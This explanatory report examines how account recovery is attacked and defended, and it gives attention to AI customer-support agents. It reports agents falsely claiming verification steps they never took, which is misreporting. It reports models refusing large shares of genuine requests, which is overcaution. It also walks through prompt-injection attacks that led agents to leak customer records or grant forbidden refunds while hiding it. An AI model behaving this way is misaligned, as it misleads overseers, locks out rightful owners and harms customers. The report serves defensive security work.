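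The agents could check claims by phoning the relative or looking up the bill, but on average they verified only about 15% of the claims they could have. DeepSeek v4 checked the most, at 32%, and still lost three quarters of the Chinese tasks. He et al. conclude that GPT-6 resisted through general caution. Attackers did much better when the researchers made the relatives unreachable, which is close to the usual situation in account recovery.

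Some agents also claimed to have taken precautions that they had not taken, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 of these unsupported claims in the Chinese tasks and GPT-6 made 54. A support agent that does this could report that it had verified a customer when it had not, as the bribed AT&T shop worker did when he moved Michael Terpin's number. A company should therefore take its record of completed checks from the verification system, not from the agent's account of the conversation.

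General caution also makes models refuse genuine requests. When the researchers sent genuine requests from real contacts, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them. An extra safety instruction cut the success rate of attacks in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, but the model then refused 55% of genuine requests. A support agent tuned that way would be very secure but would lock out many account owners. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests for this problem in customer service agents with matched pairs of customers, one honest and one deceptive. Both have the same order and return, but the deceptive customer tries to get the refund sent to an outside email address as a gift card. An agent that always agrees or always refuses can't do well with both.

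Persistence often helps an attacker against AI models, as it does against people. Cisco tested 15 models with attacks made in a single message and attacks that continued over several. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose from 2.19% in the single-message attacks to 11.16% in the longer ones, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. The rate fell for a few models.

### Genuine people who do not control the account

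Most identity checks verify that callers are who they say they are. A caller can pass such a check honestly and still have no right to the account. A former business partner, for instance, might give their real name and identity card while asking for the company's login.

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could detect scams in 300 made-up conversations between a renter and someone offering a home. Sixty were legitimate and 240 were scams. In a quarter of the scams, the contact could be a real person at a real company but had no control over the property on offer. As the model followed each conversation, it either warned the renter or advised them to continue, verify, or stop. It also had to name what was wrong.

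Claude Sonnet 4.6 stepped in on 51 of these 60 cases, but gave the right reason at that point in only 16. GPT-4o stepped in on 15 and never gave the right reason. Claude did much better on the other three kinds of scam, in which the contact was an impostor, the evidence was too thin or the payment went to the wrong place. It stepped in on all 180 of those cases and gave the wrong reason in only one.

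A wrong diagnosis does more harm in account recovery, where it determines what the agent does next, than it does to a renter, who can walk away. An agent that wrongly thinks the problem is a doubtful identity will ask for more proof of identity, and the former business partner can supply plenty. The experiment used fixed conversations in which the models only gave advice, so it does not show how often a support agent would hand over an account.

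*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a related mistake by two AI agents that someone tried to trick by email. Both recognised the attempt as social engineering and refused. But they checked their conclusion by asking a Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, when they needed to rule out that someone had taken over that same account. The account was genuine, so their conclusion was right, but an attacker who controlled the account would also have passed the check. Instagram's assistant used a similarly circular check when it sent a code to an address the attacker had just supplied.

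### Commands planted in emails and web pages

An AI support agent has to read emails from strangers. Its language model receives the company's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the instructions and treat the email only as information.

In October 2024, Microsoft published a video of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making AI agents. The agent read incoming requests, looked up the customer's history and forwarded everything to a suitable consultant, with no human involved. The security company Zenity built a simplified copy. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the copy could send emails and search customer records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Any message sent to its inbox triggered it.

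The researchers sent the agent emails containing instructions, and it replied with a list of its sources and tools. They used that information to write further emails, and the agent replied with an entire internal file and then dozens of customer records. Nobody at the imaginary company had to click anything. According to Zenity Labs, the researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it on 24 April and paid a bounty of $8,000.

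The records came from a test database. Zenity attacked a copy of McKinsey's agent, and the original may have had protections that the copy lacked. Zenity also sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) says its author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, but still calls this one sobering. Microsoft's rating and payment are better evidence that the flaw was real.

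The number of companies exposed is less clear. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) cites Zenity's figure of more than 3,500 public-facing agents open to similar attacks. SecurityWeek reports that more than 3,000 internet-facing Copilot Studio agents were found. A reachable agent may not have access to anything valuable.

Zenity's tests suggest that Microsoft's fix was mainly a filter that recognises malicious instructions. Such a filter will miss some, because attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. In December 2025, months after the fix, Tenable (2025), another security company, got a travel-booking agent built with Copilot Studio to change a price from $1,000 to $0.

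The planted text can come from someone other than the person the agent is talking to. In a test in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a user asked a telecom company's support agent, running on GPT-5.2, to summarise a forum thread that an attacker had tampered with. The agent refunded a gift-card order that was non-refundable under company rules, then returned a normal-looking summary, so the user would have seen nothing wrong.

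Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of concealed attack through a public competition, with participation from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and that no model came out clean. That is a demanding standard. Each model faced about 21,000 attacks on average, and one that failed only once in 10,000 would still have about an 88% chance of failing at least once:

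1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

Failure rates are more useful for judging progress, and they can now be very low on direct attacks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks its automated attacker sent through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rates were higher for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would usually reach an agent that reads emails or web pages.

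### Software that mistook the attacker for the customer

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, spent a few weekends in 2026 looking for flaws in companies' AI customer service agents and earned more than $50,000 in bounties. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) summarises his talk about this at DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

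The article describes about fifteen techniques, depending on how one counts the variants. Roughly half needed only a mistake in the software around the model. The rest used text that the attacker had planted or forged. None relied on appeals to sympathy or repeated pressure on the model.

In several cases, the system misidentified the sender of an email. An email contains more than one statement of where it came from, and the sender controls some of them. If one program checks one statement and another program uses a different one to choose the customer's account, an attacker can pass the check with a true statement and receive someone else's data. The same problem occurred when two programs read one unusual email address in different ways. These failures could occur even if the language model followed all its instructions, because the software had given it the wrong customer.

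Other flaws involved one-time codes. One agent required a code from the owner's inbox before it would change a phone number and allowed only a few guesses, but De Ceukelaire found a way to reset the count. A company can also limit guesses in its chat but not on its automated phone line, so an attacker can keep guessing by phone. In one case, guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number by phone, out of only 10,000 possibilities, was enough to take over an account. Human workers at AT&T and PayPal had also accepted the last four digits as proof of identity, but they would presumably have become suspicious well before a thousand guesses.

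The attack most like a traditional pretext used a forged approval. The attacker wrote a message that seemed to contain an earlier reply from the company's support staff, and the system displayed that reply as genuine. In the article's example, the agent then treated a $4,200 refund as already approved, so the attacker did not have to persuade it that the refund was deserved.

Human review of the agent's work did not always help. Some messages looked different to the reviewer and to the agent, so the reviewer could approve a harmless request while the agent acted on a different one. In another case, public comments on a company's website got into the agent's reference material, and the reviewer saw them cited in the same way as internal documents.

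Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies or say how much each flaw earned, so readers can't tell from their article how common any of the flaws is. Intigriti makes its money from the search for such flaws. The bounties suggest that the companies accepted many of the findings as real, though the makers of Chrome declined to fix one.

Employees' help desks have the same weakness. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month of authorised attacks on two AI assistants in use inside a company, one of which handled IT and security requests. The assistants acted with the broad permissions of their own service accounts, regardless of what the person asking was allowed to do, which is the confused deputy problem Hardy described. They also leaked employees' email and video-call data to colleagues in the same conversation. An attacker with an ordinary employee's stolen login could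 therefore use the assistant's permissions without having to call anyone.

### One flaw and 1,000 accounts

Tests usually report an average failure rate, which leaves out something important to a company deciding whether to replace workers with software. A hypothetical example can show the omission.

Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 accounts at each of two companies, making one request per account. At the first company, a different worker handles each request, and each worker independently has a 20% chance of giving in. At the second, identical software handles all the requests, and there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw that makes it approve every one.

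Both companies lose 200 accounts on average. The first will almost always lose between 160 and 240. The second will probably lose none, a better year than the first company's, but it has a one in five chance of losing all 1,000.

These are the two extremes. Let ρ stand for the correlation between the outcomes of any two requests, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. For n accounts and an average failure rate p, the typical distance from the average (the standard deviation) is

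√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.2, this gives about 13 accounts when the correlation ρ is 0, 127 when it is 0.1, and 400 when it is 1. Even a modest tendency to make the same mistakes therefore makes very bad outcomes much more likely.

Real workers follow the same procedures and pick up the same habits, so their decisions are not fully independent. T-Mobile's workers let all ten of the Princeton callers through in the same way. But workers differ, and one may become suspicious and raise the alarm.

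Real AI support agents are not perfectly uniform either. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. If the flawed software grants the attacker's request only half the time, the second company loses either no accounts or about 500. But if the attacker can try each account four times, the chance of at least one success per account is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and the larger loss rises to about 940 accounts. Randomness protects customers only if the company also limits repeated attempts, and De Ceukelaire's findings show how such limits can fail.

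In Nakash and colleagues' tests, repeated attempts at the same request tended to have the same outcome. GPT-4o resisted 30% of the airline attacks. If attempts at the same request were independent, it would have resisted two in a row 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). It did so about 21% of the time, a correlation of roughly 0.56. Some requests nearly always worked and others nearly always failed. This is a rough estimate from 20 cases, but an attacker who finds a request that works can expect it to keep working, including on other people's accounts.

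The same flaw can affect several companies, since many build their agents on the same few models. Zou also reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks that worked on one model worked on others.

To reduce the worst case, a check must require something that the attacker would have to obtain separately for each victim. If 600 of the 1,000 owners have a second factor that the software can't remove, a flaw that makes it approve every request exposes only the other 400. The average loss falls from 200 accounts to 80. According to Meta, second factors limited the damage at Instagram.

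Once someone notices the flaw, though, a company can correct or switch off its software for every customer at once, while retraining 1,000 workers takes months and some will slip back into old habits. If an alarm halted the agent after 50 suspicious resets, the second company would lose about 50 accounts in its bad year. By Meta's own dates, Meta took 44 days to notice the attacks on Instagram.

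## 2012 to 2026: Changes to recovery procedures and what they prevent

In 2012 Apple's phone support gave Mat Honan's attackers a temporary password during a call. Apple's support workers can no longer help even a genuine owner that quickly. Someone who has lost the devices and phone number linked to their account has to request recovery and wait, which Apple warns could take several days or more. *How long is the wait period for Apple account password reset issue?* (Afghann, 2025) is a post on Apple's forum about a child who had forgotten a password and whose account still listed an old phone number. Another user replied by quoting Apple's support article: "Contacting Apple Support can't help you shorten this time."

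### Bans, retraining and second approvals

After the Honan attack, Apple and Amazon stopped their phone workers from making certain changes. Such a ban protects well against a persuasive caller, and it also works when an attacker threatens or bribes the worker. But it covers only one action through one channel. In 2016 Eric Springer's impostor only needed a worker to read out an address, and the man who took over a phone number to reach the SEC's X account went to a shop. The support console also has to enforce the ban. Sony reportedly told customer service not to touch Nicolas Lellouche's account, but someone still took it over again.

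GoDaddy and EA promised to retrain their workers. Retraining helps when workers skip a good identity check, but not when the check relies on facts an attacker can find or when a bribed worker knowingly breaks the rules.

A second approval, such as the manager's sign-off EA introduced for email address changes, stops one frightened or bribed worker from handing over an account alone. It does little against an impostor who answers every question correctly, unless the approver gets new evidence, for example by phoning the owner.

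### Call-backs to a known number

In a call-back, the worker hangs up and calls a number that was on the account before the request. A caller who knows the owner's address, card digits and date of birth must also be able to answer the owner's phone. Faking the caller ID doesn't help, because the worker ignores the incoming number.

The main weakness of call-backs is the phone network. In 2012, Google's automated system effectively made a call-back to Matthew Prince. It rang the right number, but left a recovery code on voicemail that AT&T had just redirected to a hacker. A SIM swap defeats a call-back in the same way, so the check fails if an attacker can fool the carrier's own support desk.

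An attacker can also get around a call-back by first changing the phone number on file. During one call, Clorox's help desk changed the number that received an employee's codes, so a later call-back to that number could have reached the hacker. A company can reduce this risk by not calling numbers that changed recently and by never leaving a code on voicemail.

Customers who have lost their phones can't take a verification call. An employer can instead call the employee's manager on a number from the staff directory. Clorox's rules required an email to the manager after a reset. Calling before the reset would have been safer because the manager could have stopped it.

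### Documents, voices and faces

Some companies ask a locked-out customer to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software compares the two faces. This check stops an impostor who knows only facts about the customer. It is weaker against forgeries, and the bribed workers at Coinbase gave criminals images of real customers' documents.

The check also needs something to compare the document with. If a player opened a game account years ago under an invented name, a genuine driving licence shows who the player is but not that the account is theirs.

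A newer problem for voice checks is voice-cloning software, which can use recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. This makes little difference on most customer service lines, because the worker has never heard the customer's voice before.

Voice cloning matters more when someone accepts a voice as proof of identity, such as a bank that stores customers' voiceprints or a manager who recognises an employee on the phone. Colin Moriarty, whose PlayStation account an attacker took over in 2026, hosts a podcast, so anyone can download hours of his voice. For people with that much public audio, a familiar voice is now about as weak a proof of identity as a billing address.

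Okta recommended visual checks of callers in 2023, but these are also vulnerable to deepfakes, which are computer-generated imitations of a real person's face or voice. A video check has to establish that the face is the account owner's and that a live person is in front of the camera. A good deepfake matches the owner's face, so the defence depends on the second test.

Google introduced a check of this kind in July 2026. *Introducing selfie for sign-in* (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026) explains that the account owner records a short video in advance, turning their head to show several angles. Someone who is locked out records a second video, which Google compares with the first. Google names deepfakes as a threat and asks for simple movements to prove the video is live. It also applies its usual checks for suspicious sign-ins.

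The movements should defeat a photograph or an old recording, but they may not defeat software that generates the face as the attacker moves, because such software can follow instructions too. The announcement shows that Google takes the threat seriously, but it does not include figures on how often fakes get through, so it can't be used to judge how well the defence works. Google's design has one clear advantage over a document check, which is that a stolen passport photo is not enough, because the comparison video was recorded when the owner controlled the account.

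Face checks also reject genuine people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products with 3,991 people in the United States. Each person used their own phone to photograph their identity card and face, once for each product. The products wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of genuine people.

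One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than participants overall, a statistically significant difference. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often.

The participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a blurred photograph. A real customer could try again and might succeed. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people who abandoned the study partway through, some for technical reasons, and they would presumably have trouble with a real recovery too. The study did not measure how many impostors the products would accept.

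### Waiting periods with notice to the owner

The thieves who took Josh Jones's cryptocurrency after a SIM swap needed less than 16 minutes. A waiting period slows such thieves down and gives the owner a chance to object.

Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed* describes a hold of 6 hours to 30 days, depending on how risky the request looks. Google alerts the owner through the recovery phone and email address, and the owner can deny the request. A successful login during the wait also cancels it. Accounts with two-factor authentication may face a longer hold, according to Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed*. In the 71-site experiment by Amft and colleagues, three sites sent several warnings over waits of 3 to 14 days before removing the second factor.

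A delay stops an attacker who has deceived the company but doesn't control the owner's devices or inbox. It fails if the owner misses the warnings or the attacker can read and delete them.

*SoK* (Orsini, 2024) discusses an extreme version in which anyone who knows the account name can request access and gets it if nobody objects in time. The scheme relies on the owner being online to object. If the owner has died or become incapacitated, any relative or acquaintance who knows the account name can get access. Google's hold is safer because, after the wait, Google still has to decide that the requester is the owner.

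Apple cancels a recovery request if it detects activity on a device that is still signed in to the account. This protects an owner who is using their phone when a stranger requests recovery. But a thief who can unlock a stolen phone could presumably cancel the owner's request by using the phone. Apple tells people to switch off any signed-in device they can't use, which doesn't help someone whose phone was stolen.

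### Recovery codes and recovery contacts

A recovery code is a random secret that the owner saves in advance. It resembles the token that Norm Hardy proposed for the compiler at Tymshare, because whoever holds it can use it and nobody can work it out from public facts. If support can't override the requirement for a code, an attacker can't take over the account by persuading support. The attacker has to steal the code or trick the owner into revealing it.

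Apple offers an optional 28-character recovery key. Turning it on disables Apple's standard recovery process, so an owner without a trusted device needs both the key and a trusted phone number to reset the password. An owner who loses access and can't produce the key is locked out permanently.

Many companies are less strict about the codes they issue. Amft and colleagues received backup codes from 39 websites, then acted as if they had lost them. They still regained access to 22 of the accounts. At those sites, the codes gave owners another way to recover their accounts but did not prevent recovery through support. Only 6 of the 39 sites had tried to check that the researchers had saved the codes.

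Few people have codes. Büttner and Gruschka surveyed 94 Google users and found that 8 had codes, while 76 had a recovery email address.

Recovery contacts may suit people who lose paper backups. The account owner names trusted friends or relatives who can vouch for the owner later. Android Authority's *Recovering your Google account after a hack is going to become much* (2025) dates Google's version to October 2025. Google allows up to ten contacts, according to its *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*. A locked-out owner gets a number that expires after 15 minutes and gives it to a contact, who must select it from three numbers on their own screen.

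A new contact can't help with recovery until seven days after being added. Without this delay, someone who gets into an account for an hour could add an accomplice and use them to get back in. If Google wants further proof after the contact has helped, it places a hold on the account and notifies the owner.

Apple lets an account owner choose up to five recovery contacts and doesn't know who they are, so an impostor can't get their names from an Apple support worker. The owner has to remember them, though. Amft and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which 17 of 19 people recovered accounts with the help of trusted contacts, but some participants forgot whom they had chosen.

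Recovery contacts stop strangers who have nothing but the owner's leaked data. They are less useful against a hostile former partner whom the owner never removed from the list. An attacker can also phone a contact and pose as the owner. A cloned voice could help the attacker considerably here, because the contact knows what the owner sounds like. A contact who calls back on the owner's usual number, or meets the owner in person, is much harder to fool.

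### NIST's recovery rules

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) set out when these methods are enough. US federal agencies have had to follow NIST's identity standard since 2019, as Fatima and colleagues note. Private companies can choose to follow it.

NIST recognises four main recovery methods:

- a saved recovery code, which the owner keeps offline;
- an issued recovery code, which the service sends to an address or phone number the owner registered earlier;
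- a code that the service sends to a recovery contact;
- a repeat of the original identity check, if the account had one.

A service must support at least one, besides any documented alternative such as a conversation with a support worker.

The amount of proof needed to recover an account depends on the strength of its login, which NIST grades in three authentication assurance levels. Level 1 allows a single factor, level 2 requires two, and level 3 also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device.

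| Account | What the person must supply |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | One recovery code of any kind |
| Level 2 | Two codes obtained by different methods; or one code and a remaining login factor, such as the password; or a repeated identity check |
| Level 3, with an ordinary identity check at the start | The same as level 2 |
| Level 3, with the strictest identity check, done in person | A match with the face, fingerprint or other biometric recorded at that check |

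A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, which gives about 18 billion billion possibilities, compared with 10,000 for the last four digits of a card. The service must limit guesses, cancel a saved code after use and issue a new one. Codes sent by text or phone call expire after 10 minutes and emailed codes after 24 hours. Codes sent by post last up to 21 days within the contiguous United States and 30 days elsewhere.

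None of the standard methods accepts a billing address or a PlayStation transaction number. The code that Instagram's assistant sent to an attacker's new address would not count as an issued recovery code either, because the owner had never registered that address. A company could still try to justify its phone questions as an alternative method, and the protection would then depend on how honestly the company assesses the risk.

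The rules for level 3 are surprisingly lenient about account recovery. Even if an owner logs in only with a hardware key, a service with an ordinary identity check on file can restore the account after receiving a password and an emailed code. A fake login page can collect both the password and the code. Under the weakest-method rule from the start of this report, the whole account is only as secure as this recovery method.

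NIST relies partly on notification to make up for this. The service must support at least two notification addresses for each account and, after every recovery, notify all of them except postal addresses. It uses postal addresses in certain cases, including any recovery at level 3 and any recovery where the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code, since an attacker who controls that inbox would also receive the warning.

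The notice must tell the owner what to do if they didn't request the recovery, but NIST does not require the service to wait for a reply. It says only that recovery may involve long waits. A letter that arrives three days later can help an owner reclaim an account, but it can't return stolen cryptocurrency or protect private messages that a thief has already read.

### Google's Advanced Protection

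Google recommends its stricter, free Advanced Protection Program to people at high risk of targeted attacks. Members must log in with a passkey or security key. Google also recommends that they register a recovery phone number and email address and keep a spare passkey or security key somewhere safe.

A member of Google's Advanced Protection Program who loses every key and is logged out has to submit a recovery request. According to Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program*, the company takes a few days to verify the person and then emails the recovery address to say when they can log in again. The instructions don't include a call to a support worker, so an attacker has nobody to pressure into shortening the wait by claiming an urgent deadline. Google also doesn't let members use recovery contacts, so an attacker can't get into the account by deceiving a member's friend.

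The scheme suits journalists and campaign workers who can keep a spare key. Someone who loses their only key could go several days without email.

Members may also depend on another company's recovery procedure without realising it. An iPhone backup in Apple's iCloud contains the member's Google login, and restoring it to a new device signs that device in to Google. An attacker who takes over the Apple account may therefore get into the Google account. Honan's attackers also used his Apple account to get into his Google account in 2012, though by a different method. Google advises members to protect their iCloud accounts with security keys too.

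### What strict checks cost real owners

In this example with invented figures, a company gets 100,000 recovery requests, 500 from thieves and 99,500 from real owners. A lax rule accepts 40% of the thieves' requests and rejects 2% of the owners' requests. A strict rule accepts 4% of the thieves' requests and rejects 10% of the owners' requests.

| Rule | Accounts stolen | Owners locked out |
|---|---|---|
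| Lax | 500 × 40% = 200 | 99,500 × 2% = 1,990 |
| Strict | 500 × 4% = 20 | 99,500 × 10% = 9,950 |

The strict rule prevents 180 thefts and locks out another 7,960 owners, or about 44 for each theft prevented. It is worth adopting if a theft does more than 44 times as much harm as a lockout. That could easily be true of an account holding someone's savings, but it is less likely for a discussion forum account.

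The answer also depends on what share of requests come from thieves. If thieves made only 50 of the 100,000 requests, the strict rule would lock out about 444 extra owners for each theft it prevented. A company therefore needs to estimate its fraud rate before it can tell whether a check is too strict.

The 10% rejection rate is plausible. The best product that Fatima and colleagues tested rejected 10.5% of genuine people, which would mean about 10,400 lockouts here. The worst would reject more than half of all owners. Amft and colleagues lost an even larger share of their test accounts, though they had refused to send the identity documents that some sites asked for.

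A company could instead apply the strict rule first and send everyone who fails to a slower route, with a waiting period and warnings to the owner. Suppose the slow route restores access for 90% of the rejected owners and stops 90% of the rejected thieves. Then 995 owners stay locked out. Of the 480 thieves who failed the first check, 48 get through, which brings the total to 68 thefts. Both numbers are lower than under the lax rule, but the 9,950 owners who fail the first check have to wait.

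Preventing lockouts is better than handling recovery requests. GitHub offered developers more second factors and redesigned the setup as it pushed them towards two-factor authentication (2FA). GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that support requests about 2FA fell by a third even though more people were using it. Changes to the support team's tools also cut recovery requests that needed substantial staff work by 54%. These figures don't show how many people lost their accounts, because someone who gives up may never contact support. NIST also tells services to encourage account owners to keep at least two separate ways of logging in.

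### Permission checks outside the language model

When an AI support agent handles the request, the company can let the model hold the conversation without letting it decide who owns the account. If the customer wants a password reset, the model passes the request to a separate program written in ordinary code. That program checks the login or verification system's records for what the customer has proved, and ignores any model output about the customer. If the proof isn't good enough for a reset, the program leaves the password unchanged.

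An attacker might then use a sad story or a hidden command to get the model to request a reset and still not get the account, because the code will reject the request every time.

The design works best when the model can't supply details that an attacker could exploit. A reset function that accepts any email address needs a further check that the address belongs to the account owner. Meta promised such a check before relaunching its Instagram recovery tool. A function that sends the link only to an address already on file avoids the problem because the model doesn't choose the address.

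OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent may take, so security teams must verify on whose behalf it acts. The confused deputy problem arises here too, so an agent that logs in with its own powerful account needs a second check on the permissions of the person it is helping.

Checks run by code outside the model can still fail in three ways. The code can contain a bug, as it did at Instagram. It can receive the wrong identity, as in the email flaws that Inti De Ceukelaire found. It can also correctly enforce a bad rule. If Sony programmed a computer to require a valid transaction number, the thief with Lellouche's old screenshot would still pass.

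The same approach can protect human workers. A console that blocked changes until a check succeeded would have stopped nine of the Princeton researchers' SIM swaps. It would not stop workers from leaking information they can read, and AI agents could also leak information this way.

### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

The principle of least privilege limits that danger by giving each person or program only the access it needs for the task. An agent that answers a question about a parcel needs only the logged-in customer's order history, whereas Zenity's copy of McKinsey's agent could search everyone's records. If the surrounding software restricts the agent to one customer, a command hidden in an email can't make it hand over another customer's data.

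Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, applies similar thinking to prompt injection, which Meta calls a fundamental, unsolved weakness of language models. The rule lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these three within one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the company must use "another reliable means of validation".

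Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to collect private emails and send them to an attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send nothing until the user approves the draft.

A support agent that recovers accounts must, almost by definition, read messages from strangers, look up their accounts and change them. A company can't reduce the risk by blocking those messages, because customers send them. It can remove the agent's access to accounts and limit it to general advice, or let it prepare a reset that someone else approves.

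In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant asks the traveller for confirmation before it books anything. This can catch a command hidden in a web page, because the traveller will notice a strange booking. In account recovery, however, the person in the conversation may be the thief, who would approve the request. Approval therefore has to come from the owner through a device or address registered earlier, or from a worker with independent evidence.

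Meta warns that following the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and that users may approve requests without reading them. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

Meta published the rule seven months before it discovered the Instagram takeovers. It is not known whether the company applied the rule to its support assistant. The attackers apparently didn't use prompt injection. A team could have followed the rule by treating the tool's email address check as its "reliable means of validation", but the bug in that check would still have let the attackers in.
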